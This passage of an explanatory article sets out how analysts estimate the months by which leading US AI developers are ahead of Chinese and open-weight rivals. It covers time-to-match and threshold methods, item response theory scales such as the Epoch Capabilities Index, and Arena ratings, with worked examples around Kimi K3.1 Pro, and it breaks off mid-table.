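# Lead times between frontier AI developers and how they are measured

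## What a lead is and which developers are compared

A lead time in artificial intelligence is the number of months by which one developer is ahead of another. The developers are companies that train large general-purpose AI models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, code and images and can then answer questions, write software or work through long tasks on a computer. Outsiders estimate one company's lead over another from what they can see, mostly test scores, release dates and computing power.

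Several groups want to know how long a lead is. For people who defend computer networks, a lead is "preparation time" before attackers can run the same capabilities without safeguards, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI, or UK AISI). People who want the leading companies to slow down, including tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, see a lead as time that the leader could use to be more cautious. Governments that restrict the sale of advanced chips to China want to know whether the restrictions hold Chinese developers back.

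### Distance in time and distance in score

On a graph of test scores against date, each new model is a dot. The leader's best score so far forms one rising line, and the follower's forms another, lower and further to the right. The *lag* is the horizontal distance from the follower's newest dot to the leader's line, which shows how many months earlier the leader reached the follower's current level. A *lead* is the same distance measured from the leader's side. The *score gap* is the vertical distance from that dot to the leader's line, which is the difference between their scores on the same date, in points or per cent.

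*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), gives the scores and lags for 3 December 2026. The scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models.

| Model | Score | Score gap to the leader | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 368 | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 337 | 31 points | 93 days |
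| Ergo (Amazon) | 323 | 45 points | 177 days |

The 93 days run back to the release of Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model that had already reached Kimi's level.

The ratio of days to points in the last two columns is not fixed. Kimi scores 14 points above Ergo, which corresponds to 84 days, or six days a point. The 31 points between Kimi and Fable 5.2 correspond to 93 days, or three days a point. These rates are rough, because the leading score rises only when somebody releases a better model. But they are enough to show that a 30-point gap could mean three months or six, depending on how fast the leading score was rising at the time.

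The lag in time and the gap in scores can also change independently. Between releases, the lag grows by a day every day while the score gap stays the same. When Moonshot published the files of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the lag was 64 days, and by 3 December it was 93. The score gap can also grow while the lag stays the same. If the leader gains five points a month and the follower stays four months behind, the gap is 20 points. If both speed up to ten points a month, the gap widens to 40 points, but the follower is still four months behind.

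News reports often give only the gap in scores. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the shortfall of Chinese models at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent by October. Converting that 3 per cent into months requires knowing when an American model first scored 3 per cent below today's best.

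A score gap also depends heavily on the test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates AI models, compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) found that both scored 96 per cent on problems from one mathematics competition. On a test of rewriting programs in a different programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 per cent.

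Some evaluators report the gap between models in scores without converting it to time. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and the best American models to step 28.5. Converting this large gap into a lag would require the date when an American model first reached step 17. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave one gap in both time and scores. Since January, the best models with downloadable files had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or by 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score it builds from many tests.

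### The frontier and the companies behind it

The *frontier* is the best capability that any publicly released model has reached at a given date. It belongs to whichever company has the top model at the time, so a follower can overtake one of the leading companies and still trail the frontier. In October 2026, for example, Kimi K3.1 Pro passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on another Artificial Analysis scale, the Intelligence Index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), but Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* ranks the model only fourth. Companies also have models that they have not released, and the best of these make up the *internal frontier*, which outsiders cannot test.

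Three American companies lead in December 2026: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes GPT; and Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind makes Gemini. The American developers xAI, Meta and Amazon are behind them. xAI makes Grok, and Meta made Llama and now makes Muse. Amazon's Ergo was the best American model with downloadable files at the start of December.

Four Chinese developers come up again and again in the comparisons:

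- DeepSeek, a company little known abroad until early 2025, when its success set off a fall in American technology shares
- Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi
- Z.ai, also called Zhipu, which makes GLM
- Alibaba, the online retail group, which makes Qwen

There are many other Chinese developers, including Xiaomi and MiniMax. Gul (2026) counts three American "frontier champions" and a changing group of dozens of Chinese labs in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*.

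In any estimate of "the Chinese lag", the Chinese line on the graph therefore joins the best models of several companies, so no single company has to keep up the pace. In the spring of 2026, the strongest Chinese model that CAISI had evaluated was DeepSeek V4 Pro. By the end of July, the strongest Chinese model was probably Kimi K3, according to Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, in the Council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. The leading American model also comes from different companies at different times.

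### Open-weight and closed models

A trained model is a set of files containing numbers, called *parameters* or *weights*. Training sets these numbers, and anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of a *closed* model keeps the files and offers the model only through its own service or licensed partners. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the files. For example, anyone can download Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* from the website Hugging Face, though with 2.8 trillion parameters it is far too big for a home computer.

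Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, calls an open-weight model "open source" only if its developer also publishes the training data and code, so that others can reproduce the work. Some open-weight models also come with conditions on their use. DeepSeek uses a standard permissive licence, whereas Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million.

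Publishing weights is irreversible. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, tighten safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI points out that once the weights are published, people can strip the safeguards and run copies on private machines where nobody monitors them.

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The four key open-weight releases that Lambert lists for 2026 up to August (GLM-5, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3) all come from two Chinese developers, Z.ai and Moonshot. It is therefore easy to conflate "open" with "Chinese", as the Tom's Hardware headline *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* does.

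Comparing Chinese models with American ones is different from comparing open-weight models with closed ones. Ergo is open-weight and American, and a Chinese model can be closed, at least temporarily. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service from 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. Counting from the release of Claude Fable 5.1, it was 52 days behind as a Chinese model and 64 days behind as an open-weight one. The 12-day difference is small, but a Chinese company that never published its weights would appear only in the comparison by country. Which comparison to use depends on the question. Export controls depend on where the developer is, while a network defender needs to know whether an attacker can download the model.

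### Benchmarks, training compute and the path to release

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A model's score is usually the share of tasks it solves. The tasks may be science questions, mathematics problems, bugs to fix in real software or computer systems to break into. No single benchmark covers everything, so evaluators combine several. CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro used nine benchmarks in five fields, and Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index uses ten. Some evaluators use *private benchmarks*, whose tasks they keep secret so that developers cannot easily train their models on them.

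*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly a single addition or multiplication. Training compute measures an input to the model rather than what the model can do, which benchmarks measure.

It also differs from a country's total computing capacity, which comes up in the same debates. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage over China in total capacity at about nine to one, while Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at roughly seven to one. Developers also need that capacity for experiments and for serving customers, so a ninefold advantage in chips need not mean that any one model is trained with nine times the compute. Chinese laboratories are short of computing capacity, which Kyle Chan, in written testimony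 for a US congressional hearing in April 2026, blamed on American export controls and a lack of capital.

A model goes through several stages before an outsider can test it. The developer trains it on a vast body of text and other data (pretraining), then trains it further on examples and practice tasks (post-training). More post-training can turn an existing model into a new release, which is how Moonshot got from Kimi K3 in July to Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Staff test the finished model and may use it for their own work. The company then releases it, sometimes to chosen partners before the general public. If the model is open-weight, the weights may follow some days later.

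Public estimates nearly always measure leads from release dates, so they miss the *release delay*, the time during which a company has a model and the public does not. This delay can differ between leader and follower. Release dates also slip for reasons that have little to do with how good a model is. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One source attributed the hold-up partly to American companies' defences against *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

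### The spread of the estimates

Late-2026 estimates of how far the best followers are behind range from about two months to about nine. Wang estimates that American laboratories are six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, said about six months in The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In cyberattack and defence alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

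Some spread in these figures is expected because they compare different developers and test different things, but estimates for a single model vary almost as much. Raschka's 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro is the low end of the range. In a forum thread, *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026), the user StanislavKrym looked up the same model on the ECI, where it scores 162. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had first exceeded that score on 23 April, exactly six months before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro.

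## Measuring the time a follower takes to match a score

Raschka and StanislavKrym used the same basic method to get their lags of 64 days and six months for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both found the first date on which a closed model had reached Kimi's score, then counted from there to one of Kimi's release dates. Most published lags are versions of this *time to match*. Analysts have to decide which scores to compare, which release date to use and how close a score must be to count as a match. Any of these choices can change the result by weeks or months.

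### The threshold method

One version of the method uses many score levels instead of one model's score. The leader can be a whole group, such as all closed models, and the follower another group, such as all open-weight ones. For a single benchmark, the steps are:

1. Choose a series of threshold scores, for example every five percentage points.
2. For each threshold, start a clock when the leader first releases a model that scores that high.
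3. Stop the clock when the follower first does the same. The time on the clock is one lag.
4. If the same two models start and stop the clock at several thresholds, count that pair once.
5. Discard a threshold if some other model, which nobody ran on the benchmark, would probably have crossed it first and changed the lag a good deal.
6. Repeat for other benchmarks, then average the lags or draw a smooth curve through them.

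To illustrate the procedure, suppose the leader releases model A in January (scoring 47 per cent), B in May (58 per cent) and C in October (66 per cent). The follower releases X in April (42 per cent) and Y in September (57 per cent). It is now December.

| Threshold | Leader crosses | Follower crosses | Lag | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | January (A) | April (X) | 3 months | yes |
| 45% | January (A) | September (Y) | 8 months | yes |
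| 50% | May (B) | September (Y) | 4 months | yes |
| 55% | May (B) | September (Y) | 4 months | no, same pair |
| 60% | October (C) | not yet | still running | no |
| 65% | October (C) | not yet | still running | no |

The three counted lags average five months. Also counting the 55 per cent threshold would give B and Y double weight and lower the average to 4.75 months. The distortion can be much larger on a real benchmark, where one strong release may pass many consecutive thresholds at once.

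Model Y closes two gaps of different lengths. The leader reached Y's score of 57 per cent only in May, four months before Y came out. Before Y, the follower had also gone eight months without a model as good as model A. Raschka's method uses only the new model's exact score, so it would give four months for Y. The threshold method gives four and eight months, an average of six. Raschka's figure describes the new model, while the threshold average also includes the time users of the follower's models spent waiting for it.

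*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a forum post from summer 2025, measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' scores on WeirdML, a benchmark of deliberately odd machine-learning tasks. Open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023.

### Backward-looking and forward-looking lags

In the table, the wait at 50 per cent lasted four months, from May to September. An analyst plotting lags over time has to assign those four months to one of the two dates. Plotted at September, they are a *backward-looking lag*, the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. Plotted at May, they are a *forward-looking lag*, the time the follower took to reach the level the leader had then.

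People usually want to know the forward-looking lag. A network defender, for instance, would like to know when anyone will be able to download a model as good as today's best. But this lag can be measured only once a follower has caught up. In December, model C has gone unmatched for two months, and nobody can tell whether its lag will be three months or twelve.

The backward-looking lag can be calculated immediately because both of its dates are in the past. Most published figures are therefore backward-looking, including Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months for cyberattack and defence.

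Estimating the current forward-looking lag only from thresholds the follower has already matched gives too low a number. Suppose the leader crosses ten thresholds in June, and the follower will match five of them after three months and the other five after nine, for an average lag of six months. An analyst who looks in December sees only the five short waits and reports an average of three months. The estimate for June doubles to six months in March, when the follower matches the other five.

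In 2025, eleven months after OpenAI's o1 models raised the top closed-model score on the WeirdML benchmark, open-weight models still had not caught up. An average over only the scores that followers had matched would have left out this wait, although it was already long and still growing. A better estimate would include unfinished waits and count each as at least its current length. Medical researchers do the same with the survival times of patients who are still alive when a study ends.

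Dating each lag by the follower's release avoids this bias. In the example with ten thresholds, September has five lags of three months and March has five lags of nine months, and no later release changes either entry. But a follower that stops releasing better models adds no new entries, so the curve ends at its last value, however long the current wait has become.

The two kinds of lag are equal only if the follower stays the same length of time behind the leader. Suppose the leader now scores 80 points and the follower scores 60, which the leader scored ten months ago. The backward-looking lag is ten months. If the follower now gains four points a month, it will reach 80 in five months, so the forward-looking lag is five months. If it gains only one point a month, the forward-looking lag is 20 months.

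### Kimi K3.1 Pro at 52, 64 and 93 days

For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the time is counted from 1 September 2026, when Anthropic made Claude Fable 5.1 generally available. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), published the same day, also mentions Claude Mythos 5.1, a sister model that only vetted partners could use. Raschka counts only publicly available models, so the release of Mythos could not have set the start date.

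The 52-day period ends on 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to the model. Its length measures how long a Chinese company took to offer what an American company already offered, so of the three numbers it comes closest to comparing the developers' technical abilities.

The 64-day count ends on 4 November, when Moonshot released the weights, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the next day. This count is the relevant one for network defenders. The extra 12 days reflect Moonshot's publishing schedule rather than its skill at training models.

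The 93 days run to 3 December, and they are for someone choosing between an open-weight and a closed model on that date.

The 52-day and 64-day lags are fixed, but the 93-day lag grew to 94 the next day and will keep growing until somebody releases an open-weight model better than Kimi. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, but it scored below Kimi and so did not reset the count. If an open-weight model released on 1 January 2027 matched a closed model from 1 November 2026, the lag would fall from 121 days on 31 December to 61 the next day.

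All three numbers also depend on which index is used. Raschka used the Progress Index. On the Intelligence Index, Kimi scored 55 at launch and Fable 5.1 scored 53, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, so on that index the time would be counted from the release of Opus 5.5.

### Averages and trend lines

The daily lag climbs steadily, then drops at each release that improves on the follower's best. An average over all days is therefore higher than an average over release days. Suppose the leader improves steadily in small steps, and every four months the follower releases a model that is three months behind on the day it comes out. Raschka's lag at release is always three months. The daily lag climbs from three months to seven between releases and averages five. The threshold method also gives about five, because each release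 passes thresholds that the leader crossed between three and seven months earlier. In general, both averages exceed the lag at release by half the time between the follower's releases.

Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate of four months is a daily average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, the group took the best open-weight model available, found the last date on which the best closed model was no better, and counted the days since. Raschka's figures, measured at release, should be lower than this average even if both used the same scores.

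Trend lines fitted to such lags are unreliable. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a straight line to the open-weight lag on the Intelligence Index, which had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. Extended about six months ahead, the line reached zero around 3 December 2026. On that day Raschka found a lag of 93 days, although on a different index, the Progress Index. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, did not take the forecast seriously. The same analysis on 18 benchmarks gave an average lag of just under five months, with an almost flat trend. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while on most of the other tests it had grown moderately.

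### How close counts as a match

Test scores contain random error, so a follower that scores one point below an old leading model may be just as good. Raschka does not allow for this and measures the time from the first closed model whose score equals or exceeds the follower's. Epoch AI allowed for it in an October 2025 analysis, which counted DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 on the ECI and GPT-4 scored 126.

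The rule behind the May 2026 figure uses *bootstrapping*, a way to see how much results vary by redrawing the data at random. Epoch AI redraws its collection of benchmark results many times, with some results appearing twice and others not at all, and recalculates every model's ECI each time. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an older closed model if its ECI is higher in at least 5 per cent of the draws.

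Models are compared within each draw because a draw can raise or lower many scores together. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, has an ECI of 151.6 (uncertainty range 148 to 159), and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has an ECI of 153.7 (151 to 161). The ranges overlap heavily, but the overlap alone does not show how often Kimi K2.6 would outscore GPT-5.2 on the same set of results.

The 5 per cent rule favours the follower. If Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag would rise from four months to six. That test roughly corresponds to winning half the draws, so six months looks more like a central estimate and four more like a lower bound. The rule also favours models with few test results, because a weaker model wins one draw in 20 more easily when scores are less certain.

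The October 2025 analysis measured the time between the closed and open-weight lines at every ECI level that both had reached, then averaged those gaps. The average was 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. This estimate is imprecise. It also leaves out the levels that open-weight models had not yet reached, so it cannot be used to forecast how long they will take to get there.

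### Errors and their direction

The first model to cross a threshold often does so early because it happened to score above its true ability. An early crossing by the leader lengthens the measured lag, and one by the follower shortens it. These errors cancel only if evaluators test the same number of models from each side, and they usually test more closed models than open-weight ones.

The effect can be large on a small test. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 66 tasks for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, and the firm runs each task three times. If a model has an even chance of success on every attempt, the typical random error over 198 attempts is about 3.6 points. If evaluators test five equally good closed models and one open-weight model, the highest score among the five will be about four points above their true level on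 average, while the open-weight model's score will have no such upward bias. If the frontier rises by two points a month, the measured lag will be about two months too long.

Reporting only a model's best result increases the role of luck. Many models have several settings for how much they reason before answering (Kimi K3.1 Pro has three, as Willison notes), and the Progress Index charts in Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* show only the highest-scoring one. A developer that offers more settings therefore has more chances to get a high score by luck.

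The small number of releases also distorts the lag, because each side's best score rises in steps. If model Y in the invented example had scored 48 per cent in September instead of 57, the lag would still be four months, because the first leading model to score at least 48 per cent is B, from May. Yet Y would be only one point better than A, which came out in January. On a straight line drawn from A to B, the leader passes 48 per cent within a couple of weeks of A's release, which makes the lag nearly eight months. Steps in the leader's scores therefore shorten the lag compared with a smooth trend. In the threshold method, steps in the follower's scores lengthen it, because any threshold between the scores of two releases counts as reached only when the later one comes out.

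The staircase also means that a small revision to a model's score could change its lag by weeks. Somewhere in the 14 points between Ergo and Kimi on the Progress Index, the starting date jumps from 9 June, when Claude Fable 5 came out, to 1 September, either all at once or in a few steps.

Saturated tests, on which the best models solve almost everything, nearly always make the lag look shorter. Most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The leader can then keep improving without crossing any new score threshold, so there is no new lag to measure once the follower crosses the old ones. On CAISI's competition problems, where GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro tied, the lag would soon look like zero. A harder test would show the differences again, but the lag can't be measured on it unless someone also runs older models to find out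 when the leader first reached each score.

Missing evaluations can make the measured lag too short or too long. If nobody tested the leader's first model to reach a score, the leader appears to have reached it later than it did, and the lag is too short. Missing the follower's first such model makes the lag too long. Suppose the follower in the table had released a model in July that would have scored 50 per cent, but no evaluator ran it. The true lags at 45 and 50 per cent would then be six and two months instead of eight and four.

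This happens often with new open-weight models. In October 2025, Epoch AI warned that the current gap probably looked larger than it was, because OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and the Chinese model MiniMax-M2 still had too few test results for an ECI. In Epoch's May 2026 data, DeepSeek V4 Pro had no ECI five weeks after its release. Discarding the affected thresholds, as in step five, avoids a wrong date, but it also removes some of the newest evidence and requires guessing how an untested model would have scored.

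## Combining many benchmarks into one scale

A benchmark can't rank models while nearly all of them fail it or after it saturates. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions written to be hard for AI, the best models gained 30 percentage points in one year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* already lists that exam as retired, along with GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and MATH-500, all standard tests until recently. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, call it a mistake to measure all past models on a single set of benchmarks.

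Anyone who measures leads over several years therefore has to connect old tests to new ones. Models that took both provide the connection. In this invented example, only model B did:

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A (2023) | 50% | not run |
| B (2024) | 90% | 10% |
| C (2026) | not run | 50% |

The percentages can be turned into odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On the old test, A's odds are 1 to 1 and B's are 9 to 1, so B's are nine times as high. On the new test, C's odds are nine times B's. If these factors multiply, C's odds on any task are 81 times A's, even though A and C never took the same test. A would then score about 1 per cent on the new test and C about 99 per cent on the old one.

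*Item response theory* does this for many models and tasks at once. It comes from educational testing, where examiners needed to compare students who had answered different questions.

### The one-parameter model

CAISI uses the simplest version of the theory:

p = σ(θ − δ)

- p is the probability that a given model solves a given task.
- θ (theta) is the model's ability.
- δ (delta) is the task's difficulty.
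- σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

A model whose ability, θ, equals a task's difficulty, δ, has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at it. The name "one-parameter" refers to the single number, δ, that describes each task. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the recorded successes and failures. Adding 100 to every θ and every δ would not change the predictions, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

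The formula also gives the odds of success, p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels the difficulty δ and leaves e^(θ₁ − θ₂). Under this formula, a stronger model's odds therefore exceed a weaker one's by the same factor on every task.

When every language model takes the same test, fitting a statistical model to the results adds little to plain average scores. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) fitted the one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model, to language models' answers on one dataset. The estimated abilities correlated at 0.99 with the average scores and gave the same ranking. The method is more useful when results are missing. For instance, CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the tasks in its hacking benchmark and used a fitted statistical model to estimate a score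 of 32 per cent for the whole set.

CAISI's chart of American and Chinese models over time combines results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. Each of its five fields has equal weight, as does each benchmark within a field. A benchmark that is the only one in its field therefore counts as much as three mathematics competitions together.

CAISI reports abilities in Elo points, a unit from chess ratings. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 has 1260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800, a difference of 460, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so if the errors are independent, the factor could range from about 11 to 18.

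Fourteen times the odds does not mean fourteen times as many solved tasks:

| DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance on a task | GPT-5.5's chance on the same task |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

The difference looks even smaller in the score on a whole benchmark. If half the tasks were like those in the first row and half like those in the last, DeepSeek V4 Pro would score 50 per cent and GPT-5.5 about 80 per cent. Based on those totals, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task would be only four times DeepSeek's, because both models solve most of the easy tasks. On CAISI's program-rewriting test, where they scored 44 and 78 per cent, the factor is about 4.5.

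### How the Epoch Capabilities Index differs

The ECI uses a similar formula, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out: score = σ(α(C − D)). C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α (alpha) is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The method differs from CAISI's in two main ways. Epoch AI uses a model's total score on each benchmark instead of its result on each task, so it can include scores published by others. Each benchmark also has its own slope.

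How much an ECI point changes the odds of success depends on the benchmark's slope. For example, an 8-point gap multiplies the odds by about 2.2 with a hypothetical slope of 0.1, and by about five with a slope of 0.2.

The scale has two fixed points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and Epoch AI places every other model relative to them. These placements move when new results come in. In the data behind the May 2026 estimate, GPT-5.5 Pro was 7.8 points above Kimi K2.6. By September the gap was 10.7 points, although neither model had changed.

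Epoch AI has since switched the ECI to a Bayesian model, which starts from a range of plausible values and narrows it as data come in. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presents the new version as giving better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. Tim H (2026) soon raised a technical objection in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. A perfect score implies infinite ability on a logistic curve, so analysts have to clip 100 per cent to something slightly lower. The value they choose matters because 99.9 per cent means about ten times the odds of 99 per cent.

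Any single scale also treats ability as one quantity, even though a model can be strong at coding and weak at physics. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, a method for auditing benchmarks question by question, is instead meant to identify which capabilities each benchmark measures.

### Why points do not convert simply into months

On a common scale, dividing the score gap by the leader's rate of progress can give a different lag from the one measured directly. Epoch AI found a gap of 8 ECI points between open-weight and closed models in early 2026, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI got this rate by fitting a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that each set a new record. At that rate, 8 points is about seven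 months, but the lag that Epoch AI measured directly was four months.

Most of the difference comes from Epoch AI's lenient 5 per cent rule for a match. Without it, the lag is six months.

The remaining month is within the uncertainty of the growth rate. In the May data, the frontier rose 9.4 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 13 points a year. In the September data, it rose 11.7 points between the same two models, or 16.5 a year. An 8-point gap would be 7.3 months at the first rate and 5.8 months at the second.

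The frontier also moves in jumps. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April, it was 6.1 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, or 5.3 months at 14 points a year. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and dividing the new gap by the same rate gave 6.6 months. The time to match, counted from the release of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, grew only from 153 to 156 days.

Dividing the score gap by the usual rate of progress can also understate the lead in months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap on 1 September at 5 ECI points, or a little over four months at the usual rate. But on Epoch AI's scores, GPT-5.4 Pro had passed the level of Kimi K3, the best open-weight model, on 5 March, almost six months earlier. The top score had hardly risen since April, so the gap in points had stayed small.

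The rate of improvement changes over longer periods. Models without extended reasoning had improved by only about 6 points a year, and at that pace an 8-point gap would be 16 months. Progress may now be faster than 14 points a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, when Epoch AI's earlier trend line had reached only about 168. One model is weak evidence for a new trend, especially since the method changed in between, but it is a reason not to use the old rate for the newest gaps.

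Time to match avoids the conversion because it depends only on the order of the models. Stretching the top half of the scale to twice its length would double the gaps there in points, but it wouldn't change the date on which any model first passed another. On such scales, the spacing between models is also less reliable than their order. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built an ability scale from benchmark results to track AI prices adjusted for quality. Removing the benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into training data left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with an agreement of 0.998, but moved the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, against a total decline of 0.73, because the distances between models had changed.

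### Arena ratings and percentage gaps

Some widely quoted gaps are based on people's preferences rather than tests with right answers. On Arena, a public website, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into Elo-like ratings. In March 2026 the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the top Chinese one, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Stanford HAI reported the 39-point difference as 2.7 per cent and concluded that the gap between the two countries had "effectively closed".

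A 39-point lead means odds of 10^(39/400), or about 1.25 to 1, so the American model should win about 56 per cent of votes between the two. The 2.7 per cent is 39 divided by 1,464, and it has no useful meaning because the zero point of the ratings is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6 per cent, but the leader would still win about 56 per cent of the votes. Stanford HAI gives two percentages for the same 49-point gap between closed and open-weight models. Dividing by the higher rating gives 3.3 per cent, and dividing by the lower gives 3.4 per cent.

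The Next Web (2026) compared the 2.7 per cent with benchmark gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023 and wrote that the gap had "collapsed". The 2023 figures are differences in the share of questions answered correctly, so they cannot be compared with the 2.7 per cent. Stanford HAI does give Arena gaps between closed and open-weight models for both dates. The leader was 174 points ahead in May 2023 and 49 ahead in March 2026, so its expected share of votes fell from 73 to 57 per cent. This gap did narrow, but much less than The Next Web's comparison suggests.

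A vote share also doesn't directly measure time. In February 2025 DeepSeek-R1 was only 5 Arena points behind OpenAI's o1, which means an almost even split of the votes. On the Progress Index, Raschka puts the same model 130 days behind at its release. If both answers satisfy the voter, the vote is close to random, even if one model is much better at harder work. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that a high Arena rating may partly reflect tuning to the site, since developers can test several variants privately.

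Bloomberg Intelligence's gap of 6 per cent in June 2026 is harder to interpret. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* mentions Chinese models' places on LiveBench, a ranking based on test scores, but does not explain how the analysts calculated the percentage. If the figure is a shortfall in an average test score, its meaning depends on how high the scores are. If the leader scores 50 per cent, a follower that is 6 per cent behind scores 47, and the leader's odds are 1.1 times the follower's. If the leader scores 95, the follower scores 89.3, and the leader's odds are 2.3 times the follower's. As with any score gap, the lead in months also depends on how fast the leader's average was rising.

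The same goes for the later figure of about 3 per cent, so the fall from 6 per cent does not show that the lag in months halved. China Daily links the change to DeepSeek's release of V4.1 Flash in September. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave an updated version of that model 32 points on its new index, against 58 for the leader, a shortfall of 45 per cent.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro on two Artificial Analysis indexes

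Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked second on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index at its launch in October 2026, but by early December it was about three months behind on the company's other combined score, the Progress Index.

Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on current tests, which the firm changes often. Versions 4.2 and 4.3 came out three days apart in September, according to the change log in its *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*. Version 5 followed on 27 October, four days after Kimi's launch. In that version, Kimi fell from 3 points behind the leader to 12 points behind (46 against 58), and at least six models were now ahead of it.

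Artificial Analysis had removed three tests, added two and revised three others. Private questions or withheld answers now account for 60 per cent of the index. Three science and knowledge tests, all new or revised, explain most of Kimi's drop:

| Test | Weight in the index | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks on a computer) | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
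| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (research physics) | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |

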